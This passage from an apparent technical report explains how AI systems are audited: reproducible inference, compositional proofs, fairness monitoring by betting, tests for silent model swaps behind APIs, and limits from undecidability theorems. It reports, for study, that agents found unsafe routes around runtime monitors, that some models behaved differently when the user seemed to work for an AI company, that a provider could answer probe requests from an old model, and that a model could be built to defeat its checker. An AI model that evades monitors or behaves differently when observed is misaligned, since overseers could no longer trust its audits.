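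A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. But Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

The main cause is how busy the server is. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. For a single request, the graphics processor may split the work in two and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, it has enough work to give each one its own unit, which calculates a + b + c + d in sequence. The two results may differ in their last digits. If two tokens are almost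 equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to use the same order for every batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adopting the same approach in another serving program. At higher temperatures, the provider also has to fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed alone doesn't remove the numerical variation.

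Making answers reproducible slows a server down. Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order operations could cut the tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a reproducible answer slowed a server with 11 requests by 56%. CoRun reduces the slowdown by always filling the batch to the same size while the model writes its answer. In one test, a step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with fixed-order operations and 32.6 with CoRun.

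Reproducible software gives an auditor a simple way to check whether the provider used the stated model. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a checker can rerun a query once and look for an exact match. A fixed and known order would also meet the condition in Szász and colleagues' first result, if someone built a verifier that followed that order. But CoRun's promise of identical answers applies only when the weights, settings, hardware and software are the same, and real services often mix several types of processor. Reproducibility matters less for estimating rates, because an estimate based on a sample of real conversations already includes the effects of server load and random draws.

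### What surrounds the model

Even a perfectly reproducible model is only part of what users deal with. When a customer sends the bank's chatbot a message x, the reply is closer to

F(Mₖ(s, d(x), x, r))

Here s is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the customer doesn't see, and d(x) is the set of documents a retrieval program finds for this message. Sampling uses random numbers r. A router chooses model k from several behind the same address, and F is a filter that can block or replace the answer. If the chatbot can use tools, such as one that looks up a balance, the results go back to the model as further input. A proof or test of one model M covers the reply only if it also accounts for everything else in the formula.

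In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in the systems around several Claude models degraded their answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. A server misconfiguration corrupted some outputs, and a compiler bug interfered with token selection. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the compiler bug did not affect the same models on other companies' platforms. Anthropic also failed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4, despite full access. An auditor who inspected the weights, or tested the model through another platform, would have had little chance of finding the bug.

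### A fair network in an unfair system

A property proved for one component can fail for the whole system. Suppose an auditor proves that the bank's loan network f ignores the applicant's group, so that f(x, A) = f(x, B) for every application x. The network refuses anyone with less than two years in their current job.

The bank then lets people apply by letter and uses a language model, g, to extract the figures. Two applicants write in 2026 that they joined their employer in 2021 and took parental leave until 2025. The letters are identical except for the first names, one common in group A and the other in group B. For the first applicant, g counts from 2021 and reports five years. For the second, it counts from the end of the leave and reports one. The network approves the first and refuses the second:

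f(g(letter A), A) ≠ f(g(letter B), B)

The proof about f is still correct, because f treats equal figures equally. But the figures are no longer equal when they reach f, and further analysis of f would not reveal the problem.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that statistical guarantees are also hard to combine. If g misreads at most 1% of letters and f decides wrongly on at most 2% of correctly read applications, the bank can add the two and say that at most 3% of decisions are wrong, provided both percentages refer to the same applicants. Multiplying error rates is riskier because it requires the errors to be independent. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful answers would then together miss 0.01%, but they may well miss the same answers, in which case the second filter adds nothing.

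### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have long used assume-guarantee reasoning to prove properties of systems too large to analyse at once. For each part, they prove that if the input satisfies an assumption A, the output satisfies a guarantee G. If one part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption, they can join the two proofs. Suppose the bank wants to show that its system approves everyone who enters an income above 80,000 and no debts on a form with fixed fields.

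| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input program | The applicant enters an income above 80,000 and no debts | These figures reach the network unchanged, and all others are within the permitted ranges | Software verification |
| Loan network | The figures are as the input program guarantees | The exact score is at least 0.502 | Neural-network verification |
| Computer arithmetic | The computer uses the stated number format and rounding | The computed score is within 0.001 of the exact one | Rounding analysis |
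| Decision program | The computed score is at least 0.501 | The bank approves the loan | Software verification |

Each row establishes what the next one assumes, so together the proofs cover the path from the form to the decision. If the bank used letters instead of the form, the first row would require a proof that a language model always extracts the right figures. Current verifiers cannot provide such a proof, so keeping the form is much easier. When a system connects several small networks, a verifier may be able to analyse them together, and the competition's 2026 specification format can describe properties involving more than one network.

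One can often choose a property that requires no assumption about the model. Suppose the bank's chatbot can refund fees. An ordinary program between the chatbot and the payment system could allow refunds only to the customer's own account, up to a total of 100 euros a month. If that program is correct and the chatbot has no other way to make payments, the limit holds whatever the model writes, even if a customer has tricked it. Programs like this are practical to verify because they are short and their rules are precise. Manino and colleagues note that engineers routinely use software verifiers to find bugs in industrial code or prove that there are none.

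The rule has to cover the whole sequence of actions. A limit of 100 euros per refund would let the chatbot make ten refunds of 90 euros. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors, which check an agent's actions as it works, cover only single steps or short sequences. In one of the studies, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

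A refund limit is easy to write as code because the payment system records amounts and accounts. It is much harder to write code that checks whether a chatbot has explained a fee correctly, or whether a robot's next movement could hurt someone.

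## Models and users that change after the audit

Even a guarantee that covers a whole system describes it only at one point in time. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook users to a chronological news feed and left a control group on the usual algorithm. The chronological group saw more untrustworthy content, which made the algorithm look comparatively harmless. Clegg (2023) cited this study and three related papers on Meta's behalf in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, arguing that there is little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation.

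But Meta changed the algorithm during the study. It made 63 emergency "break glass" changes, some of them to slow the spread of misinformation about voter fraud, and the published paper did not account for them. Five social scientists raised this problem in a September 2024 letter to *Science*, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Their letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that the emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group. The study had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta ran partly in emergency mode. Its estimate may be right for those weeks, but it is weak evidence about the feed in an ordinary month.

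### Which assumption fails

An audit can also go out of date even if the provider does nothing, because users change and some systems learn from their users. How this affects a guarantee depends on its type.

| | Provider updates or swaps the model | Users send different inputs | System learns or keeps a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that fails | The audited model is the one in use | The test inputs resemble the real ones | The answer depends only on the current input |
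| Rate estimated from a sample | Describes the old model | May be wrong for the new users | May be wrong, and records may not be independent |
| Worst-case proof about a network | Describes the old network | Still holds for every input in the proved set | Holds only if the weights stay fixed and the proof covers the memory |
| Proof that the sealed model gave an answer | Fails for any answer the old model would not have given | Still valid | Valid if the weights stay fixed and the memory counts as an input |

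Suppose the bank's chatbot keeps notes on each customer. Its reply is then f(x, m), where x is the message and m the notes. An auditor who opens a new account for every test measures f only with empty notes, while a customer who has complained three times may get different answers. If the auditor instead sends many messages from one account, the records aren't independent, because each reply can affect the next. The auditor would have to sample whole customer histories and count each history as one record.

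### How far a change in users can move a rate

When only the users change, a measured rate can move by at most the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old inputs and under the new ones. This is the same limit given earlier for unrepresentative test data. Suppose an auditor measures a failure rate of 2% in January, and the distance between January's messages and June's is 0.05. June's failure rate is then between 0% and 7%.

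The upper end is pessimistic. A distance of 0.05 means that, in effect, new messages have replaced 5% of the old ones, so

new rate = old rate + 0.05 × (failure rate on the new messages − failure rate on the messages they replaced)

The rate reaches 7% only if the chatbot always fails on the new messages and never failed on the ones that disappeared. Suppose instead that 90% of January's messages were about fees, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% were about mortgages, with a failure rate of 11%, so the overall rate was 2%. If the share about mortgages rises to 15% and nothing else changes, the distance is again 0.05, but the overall failure rate rises only to 2.5%.

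The auditor still has to justify an upper limit on the distance, and an observed change gives only a lower limit. If the share of messages in Spanish rises from 3% to 11%, the distance is at least 0.08, but it could be larger because the messages may also have changed in ways that nobody measured. Drawing a new sample in June and judging the answers again is usually easier than justifying an upper limit.

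### Detecting a new model behind the same interface

Outsiders can rarely see an update, so they infer it from the model's answers. With the bank's loan model, the auditor can resend January's applications, and a single different decision reveals a change. Godinot found that a simple baseline did at least as well as most published methods for recognising a classifier from its answers. A chatbot is harder to check because it may answer the same question differently each time. The auditor therefore needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

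Most recent work builds on the test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed:

1. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, from the service at an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model.
2. The auditor later sends the same prompts to the service and collects a second set of answers.
3. For every two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they match.
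4. The auditor adds the average similarity within the first set to that within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If answers match at 30% of positions within each set but only 24% between them, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.48 = 0.12. For identical models it should be close to zero.
5. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates. If the original result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

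At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this test detected compressed and watermarked versions of five language models with a median probability of 77.4%. It detected every replacement by a different model, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

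In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send a service 100 ordinary user messages, once each, which makes the test harder for the provider to recognise. They also run a trusted copy of the model 100 times on each message, score all the answers by how predictable their words are to the copy, and record where the service's answer ranks. If the service is running the same model as the copy, every rank is equally likely.

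In simulations, providers sent some share of requests to an altered model. Averaged over all shares from zero to 100%, the test detected 4-bit compression 39% to 64% of the time and hidden instructions to ignore safety rules 86% to 90% of the time. It detected 8-bit compression only 5% to 13% of the time, not far above its 5% false-alarm rate. The auditor needs a copy of the weights, so the test doesn't work for closed models.

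An auditor who only compares a service with its own past behavior doesn't need a copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These values vary between requests, so the auditor compares their averages over two periods. The method could detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints (each being one model as offered by one provider) that the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned log probabilities.

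The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's output text. The auditor looks for short prompts to which the model gives different first tokens at temperature zero. This happens when two tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable, so that rounding and server load determine which one appears. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the tokens appears. The auditor sends five such prompts three times each. If the ties are even, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times on any one prompt a quarter of the time, but on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

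| Test | What the auditor sees | Answers per test | Score | Requests per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text | 250 | 0.67 | 25 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities of one token | 10 | 0.92 | 1 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | One token | 15 | 0.90 | 15 | $2.20 |

The score is again the AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The figures come from deliberately small changes to models with at most nine billion parameters, and the two papers used different sets of models, so small differences between scores mean little. In the 2026 paper, Gao's test did better at temperature zero, where it scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

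Commercial services change often. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to find 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in just over four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year after adjusting for how long each endpoint was observed. Most affected models with public weights, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

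Chauvin and colleagues used tied prompts to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found changes on 8 of them. The provider Together AI confirmed one of the changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion.

An alarm doesn't show whether the change matters, since new hardware or a security fix can trigger one. The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on services that resell access to commercial models, and warns that passing it does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A provider could also recognise an unusual request such as "x" and answer it from the old model.

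Even without deception, a model's answers may depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found in August 2026 that leading models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a monitor that always uses the same account could miss a change that affects only other users.

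### Monitoring by betting

False alarms add up when an auditor repeats a test over time, just as they do when an auditor tests many subgroups. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, an auditor who checks every hour would get one about every six weeks. If a compliant bank is tested for fairness every week on new data at the 5% level, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

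Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replace the separate tests with one that never has to end. The auditor bets imaginary money against the bank's claim, here that it approves both groups at the same rate:

1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next two decisions, one from each group, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the bank favours group A, and a negative one that it favours group B.
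3. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(a − b), where a and b are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the auditor reports a violation. Otherwise the auditor returns to step 2.

With a stake of 0.5, the wealth grows by half whenever the bank approves only the applicant from group A, halves whenever it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same. A short run might look like this:

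| Pair of applicants | Whom the bank approves | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Only A, twice | 2.25 |
| 3 | Both | 2.25 |
| 4 | Only A | 3.38 |
| 5 | Only B | 1.69 |
| 6 to 8 | Only A, three times | 5.70 |
| 9 | Neither | 5.70 |
| 10 to 12 | Only A, three times | 19.2 |
| 13 | Only A | 28.8 |

The auditor reports a violation after the thirteenth pair. If the bank's claim were true, the expected wealth after each pair would equal the wealth before it. Because wealth can never become negative, Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching 20 to 1/20. This is because, if the auditor stops on reaching 20, the average final wealth over many such audits is still at most 1, whereas it would exceed 1 if more than 5% of them had reached 20. The 5% limit therefore applies to the whole period of monitoring, however long it lasts.

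Real gaps are usually much smaller than the one in this run. If the bank approves 62% of group A and 55% of group B, the best fixed stake is about 0.14, and the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 600 pairs. The auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts it after each pair based on the results so far.

To test a five-point limit instead of exact equality, the auditor plays two games at once, one for each direction of the gap. The multipliers are 1 + λ(a − b − 0.05) and 1 + λ(b − a − 0.05), and the auditor reports a violation when the wealth in either game has grown forty-fold. If the true gap is seven points, this takes roughly 9,000 pairs, because the gap exceeds the limit by only two points. The stake λ must not be negative in either game. The range that Chugg and colleagues give includes negative stakes, but these would increase the auditor's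 wealth when the gap is below the limit, so the auditor could accuse a compliant bank.

The false-alarm limit holds even if the model or the applicants change, as long as the expected difference between the two decisions at each step is within the claimed limit, whatever happened before. The bank can therefore retrain its model every month while the auditor continues the same game. However, the auditor needs decisions from a representative sample of current applicants, or must know how the sample differs from them and weight the results accordingly.

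Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Without a correction for repetition, the ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms. In the few cases where they found a real gap sooner than betting did, their false-alarm rate was above 50%. With a correction they were usually slower than betting, but this correction was severe because it halved the permitted error rate at every test, leaving about 0.005% for the tenth. An auditor who planned 52 tests could instead allow each about 0.1%. This would make the ordinary tests more competitive, but the auditor would still have to stop after the 52nd test.

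Testing by betting limits false accusations, but a bank isn't certified as fair just because the auditor's wealth process stays low. The gap between groups may be too small to detect yet, or may have lasted only a few weeks. Chugg and colleagues guarantee eventual detection only for a gap that persists.

### Certificates during use and after small updates

Cryptographic certification can also continue after a system is deployed. Of the nine certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, two check fairness while the system is running, one between groups and the other between individuals. Franzese and colleagues proposed the group scheme, which Godinot and colleagues describe as certifying fairness on the data that the provider receives during deployment. This scheme does not need test data that resemble future customers' data, but the provider has to keep producing proofs.

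A runtime monitor can check only what it can observe. The approval gap is visible as soon as the bank makes its decisions, but equal opportunity depends on who repays, which may take years to find out. *Science of Safe AI* calls this lack of correct answers during operation the main limit of runtime monitoring. The auditor can still have people judge a small random sample of the chatbot's answers each week and bet on their verdicts.

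After a small update, the auditor may be able to keep part of an old proof. Take the earlier proof that certain applicants score at least 0.502, where 0.5 is enough for approval. Suppose the bank then adjusts only the last layer of the loan network, which multiplies the outputs of 50 neurons by weights and adds them up. The old proof also showed that none of these outputs is negative or greater than 2. If no weight changes by more than 0.00001, the score changes by at most

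50 × 2 × 0.00001 = 0.001

The new score is therefore at least 0.501, and the bank still approves these applicants. If the update changes earlier layers, the verifier can reuse the old proof's list of cases but has to calculate new bounds for each one.

Statistical results carry over in a similar way. If the old and new models disagree on at most 1% of inputs, a failure rate of 2% can rise to at most 3%. The auditor can estimate the disagreement rate by running both models on recent inputs and counting how often they differ, without anyone having to judge which model was right. If the models agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen loan applications, the rule of three gives a disagreement rate of at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This method is useful for loan decisions but not for chatbots, because two chatbots may word almost every answer differently even when the content is equally good.

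### When to audit again

These bounds suggest a rule for deciding which updates require a new audit. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 5% and the auditor has shown that the actual rate is at most 2%, which leaves a margin of three percentage points. An update that changes at most 1% of answers uses up one point of that margin. If the auditor can also show that the input distribution moves a distance of at most 0.01 a month, each month uses up another point. The old result expires after two months, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

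Each updated model should be compared with the version that the auditor tested. Ten updates that each change 1% of answers can together change 10%, even if each looks unimportant alone. In live use, the log-probability monitor could miss this gradual change because it compares each day with the day before. The monitor that uses tied prompts avoids this problem by keeping the original answers as a reference.

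Since few auditors can establish a reliable limit on how fast users change, they also need triggers for further checks that don't depend on such a limit. When the provider announces a major update, the auditor should test it on fresh data before release. If the outputs change without explanation, the auditor should first question the provider and then, if the answers are unsatisfactory, run a wider audit. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their own monitor as a cheap alarm for identifying services that need a closer look. A betting alarm, by contrast, is already evidence of a violation, so the regulator can act on it without another audit.

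Repeat audits on a fixed timetable are still necessary to catch changes that trigger no alarm, but they suit some systems poorly. A hospital may want to retrain a diagnostic model whenever new patient data arrive, and a full clinical evaluation each time would be too slow. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the lack of statistical tools for this situation as a significant problem.

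## What impossibility theorems and missing specifications rule out

Better tools and more computing power could reduce many of the difficulties described so far. Several recent papers argue that other limits are permanent, because theorems published between 1931 and 1974 show that nobody can verify the safety of AI systems in general. The theorems are correct, but whether they affect an audit depends on the exact statement of each one.

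### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. A behavioural property is one that depends only on the program's answers. "Never approves an applicant under 18" is a behavioural property, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" isn't, because two programs of different lengths can give the same answers.

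The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the rule about applicants under 18. Take any program a and any input i, and write a new loan program t that works as follows:

1. When an application arrives, t sets it aside and runs a on i.
2. If a stops, t approves the application, whatever the applicant's age.

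If a runs forever, t never approves anyone and so obeys the rule. If a stops, t approves children and breaks it. Running the checker on t would therefore reveal whether a stops. No procedure can determine this for every a and i, so the perfect checker can't exist. A similar construction works for any other behavioural property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI models in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They also describe a model designed to defeat a given checker. The model contains a copy of the checker, runs that copy on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

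### What the theorem leaves open

Melo and colleagues stress that this result is about arbitrary programs. The bank's auditor has to check only one program, the loan model, and so doesn't need a procedure that works for every program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that the loan model refuses all applicants under 18, and the proof is very short if the program begins by refusing them.

Some individual programs may lack a proof for a different reason. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system covering basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose a loan program searches through all the proofs in such a system and approves a child only if it finds a contradiction. The program will never approve a child, but the system can't prove this. Someone could still prove it in a stronger system, and no bank has a reason to write such a program.

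Ordinary neural networks are easier to check in principle, because they stop after a known number of steps and accept a limited number of inputs. Suppose the bank's form has fields for age (0 to 100), years in the current job (0 to 50), and income and debts in whole thousands up to a million. That allows about 5.2 billion applications, and at a million decisions a second, an auditor could try them all in less than an hour and a half. A language model also has a finite number of possible prompts, so the question is decidable there too, but as noted earlier, there are far too many prompts to try. The obstacle is computing time, as with the NP-completeness of network verification.

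An AI agent with unlimited memory that could keep acting and taking notes forever might be able to run any program, so Rice's theorem would apply to such agents as a class. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to guarantee that a system always stops. Commercial services already limit running time and memory because both cost money.

Designers can also build systems whose properties are easy to prove. One method is to start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Another is to put a program that accepts or rejects answers, called a judge, between the model and the user. If the judge rejects an answer, the system sends a standard one that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always stops. The refund limit on the bank's chatbot is similar. Melo and colleagues point out that the hard part is writing the judge.

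Rice's theorem also permits a verifier that accepts any program but sometimes answers "unknown". It rules out only a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every program.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite hardware doesn't make alignment verifiable for a general intelligence that can rewrite itself. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no procedure could confirm every safety claim that holds across all finite machines. However, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified in principle at a given moment, though perhaps not in a feasible time. An audit certificate usually covers only one such system at a given moment.

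The paper's second result is that no algorithm can tell in general whether a certified property will survive the system's next change to itself. This again concerns arbitrary changes. If a system installs a new version only after a checker has accepted a proof that the property still holds, every installed version will have the property. It will also reject some harmless updates because it can't prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita calls such restrictions structural sacrifices, which seems fair. But the paper also claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Read literally, this is too strong, because the bank can retrain its chatbot every month while keeping the same verified refund limit in place.

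### Incompleteness and complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it has to contain roughly the whole record.

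In Hasan's theorem, each x is a record of a single interaction, made up of an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem says that for any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list, and for every sufficiently large n, the system can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose a formal system could prove that K(x) > 1,000,000 for some specific string x, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A program could then go through all the system's proofs until it found such a statement, and print the x in it. The program would need to contain only the system's rules and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits. If the rules take up a few thousand bits, this program is much shorter than a million bits and prints x, so K(x) can't be greater than a million.

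This argument doesn't depend on what P means. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published the same limit for "K(x) > n" alone in 1974, and adding a second condition can't make a statement easier to prove. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above some level of complexity. That doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x). If a customer sends the bank's chatbot a million random characters and receives a 90-euro refund, a verifier can confirm that the refund is below the 100-euro limit. The verifier can't prove that the message has no shorter description, but an auditor doesn't need to know that.

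The theorem's instances are records of single interactions, not deployed models. One could encode a model's weights as x, and for a large model their complexity might well exceed the threshold. The unprovable statement would still be about how far the weights can be compressed, not what the model does.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This can be a good design, but the theorem doesn't support it, because if the verifier's formal system contained no proof of P(x), there would be nothing to attach.

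### Computability and the EU AI Act

In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024), the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok and three co-authors make a legal version of the impossibility argument. They ask whether digital computers can satisfy principles such as transparency, accountability and a right to explanation. They treat computability as a precondition for trustworthiness, meaning that an algorithm must be able to approximate the correct answer to any desired accuracy, with a known error.

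One impossibility theorem models digital hardware as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. The machine receives each input, a real number, as a series of ever closer approximations. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can classify every input correctly if two of the classes touch.

Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns at least 40,000 euros, and an applicant earns exactly that. The machine reads 40,000.0, then 40,000.00, and so on. If it stops after some number of digits and approves the loan, it would also approve someone whose income is lower by an amount too small to show in those digits. If it instead keeps reading until the digits prove that the income is at least 40,000, it never gives an answer.

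A second theorem shows that for any learning algorithm and any size of dataset, there is a network whose exact behaviour the algorithm can't recover from examples of that network's answers. Boche and colleagues conclude that requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation may be impossible to meet on digital hardware when the task involves continuous quantities.

Both problems disappear if the task uses numbers with a fixed number of decimal places and, for classification, a limited range. The algorithm can then store every answer in a table. The bank's rule already works this way because the bank records incomes in cents, refusing an applicant who earns 39,999.99 and approving one who earns 40,000.00. A program that classifies tumours by size is different because it rounds a continuous quantity. Boche and colleagues prove that if the original problem isn't computable, no algorithm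 can tell for every input whether the rounded version gives nearly the same answer.

The designers of such a program could have it refer patients near the cut-off to a doctor. Boche and colleagues find that letting a program report an error usually doesn't make a classification problem computable in their sense. But a hospital can accept a program that falls short of this, for instance one with a narrow band of sizes in which measurement error determines whether it answers or refers the patient.

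They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on how the task is described, and that their notion of trustworthiness is strict. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy from high-risk systems. The results also bear only weakly on explanations, since a bank can tell an applicant which recorded income and which rule led to a refusal, whether or not the rule is computable for all real numbers. The theorems are a good reason not to write a law that requires perfect decisions about continuous measurements, but they don't show that the existing requirements are impossible to meet.

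### From an output range to serious harm

All these theorems assume that someone has already stated the property precisely, but nobody has done so for many of the properties people care about most. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda based on a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification, and "validation" for checking that the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof can help with verification, but validation requires evidence about those needs.

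The further a claim reaches beyond the computer, the more someone has to model before a proof can begin.

| Claim | What someone has to describe mathematically |
|---|---|
| The loan score is between 0 and 1 | The network and its arithmetic |
| The chatbot refunds a customer at most 100 euros a month | The payment program and every route to it |
| Nobody can copy the model's weights without permission | The software, the hardware and who has access to them |
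| The chatbot causes no serious harm | The customers, what they do with its answers, and which outcomes count as serious harm |

The third claim is still fairly narrow. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of AI security, and formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. The paper's description of this area mentions preventing specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending out data without authorisation.

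For the last claim, suppose the chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about pausing her mortgage payments. The harm depends on whether she follows it, how much she has saved and how her lender reacts. A simple model might assume that only wrong advice can cause serious harm, so that

P(serious harm) = P(wrong advice) × P(serious harm, given wrong advice)

Suppose an auditor shows that at most 0.5% of conversations contain wrong advice, and assumes that 2% of those lead to serious harm. The calculated limit is then one seriously harmful conversation in 10,000. If the true share is 20%, the limit should be one in 1,000, and the original figure is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The result also depends on someone's decision about what counts as serious harm, such as including the loss of a home but not a missed payment.

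### The guaranteed safe AI debate

In 2024 David Dalrymple and others proposed a family of approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI. Their aim is to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees with a high level of assurance. Each approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
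- A verifier provides a proof certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The most important qualification is that the guarantee is relative to the world model. In the mortgage example, the world model contains the 2% figure, the specification sets the highest acceptable probability of serious harm, and the verifier confirms that the system stays below that limit if the 2% figure is right. Song and colleagues list several ways to pursue such guarantees, including translating what a network has learned into formally verified code, but they say world models with formal guarantees are still difficult to construct.

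*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the physical world. For example, formal verification of the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software ruled out certain bugs in the code, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely.

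Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Even with a good model, researchers would lack detailed data about the starting conditions. Dickson expects AI to help with this only once it far surpasses human experts, which would be too late. Finally, Dickson objects that a customer can't easily confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Cryptographic commitments and secure hardware can partly solve this for a model's weights, but not for the wiring of a DNA synthesiser.

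Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't require a zero failure rate, because the specification can itself contain probabilities. This corrects Dickson's description of the goal, but the difficulty of modelling remains, since a proven probability is only as reliable as the world model behind it.

Another reply was that Dickson had attacked a broader claim than supporters had made. A manufacturer could try to prove that a synthesiser never makes certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. Relying on a list makes the proof much more realistic, but it also means the proof offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

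The disagreement is sharpest over modeling and protecting human psychology. Defenders say the approach suits AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A sound approximation would have to include everything a person might do in response to a message. That would probably allow almost any outcome, so the verifier could prove very little.

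A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also objects that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if one had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because monitoring can reveal that the world model is wrong. If the bank found that 20% of badly advised customers suffered serious losses, it would know that its guarantee no longer held. A more sympathetic commenter thought much of the plan unrealistic but saw real promise in using AI to make software more secure. The world model is also easiest to write for software, since programmers have already defined what each instruction does.

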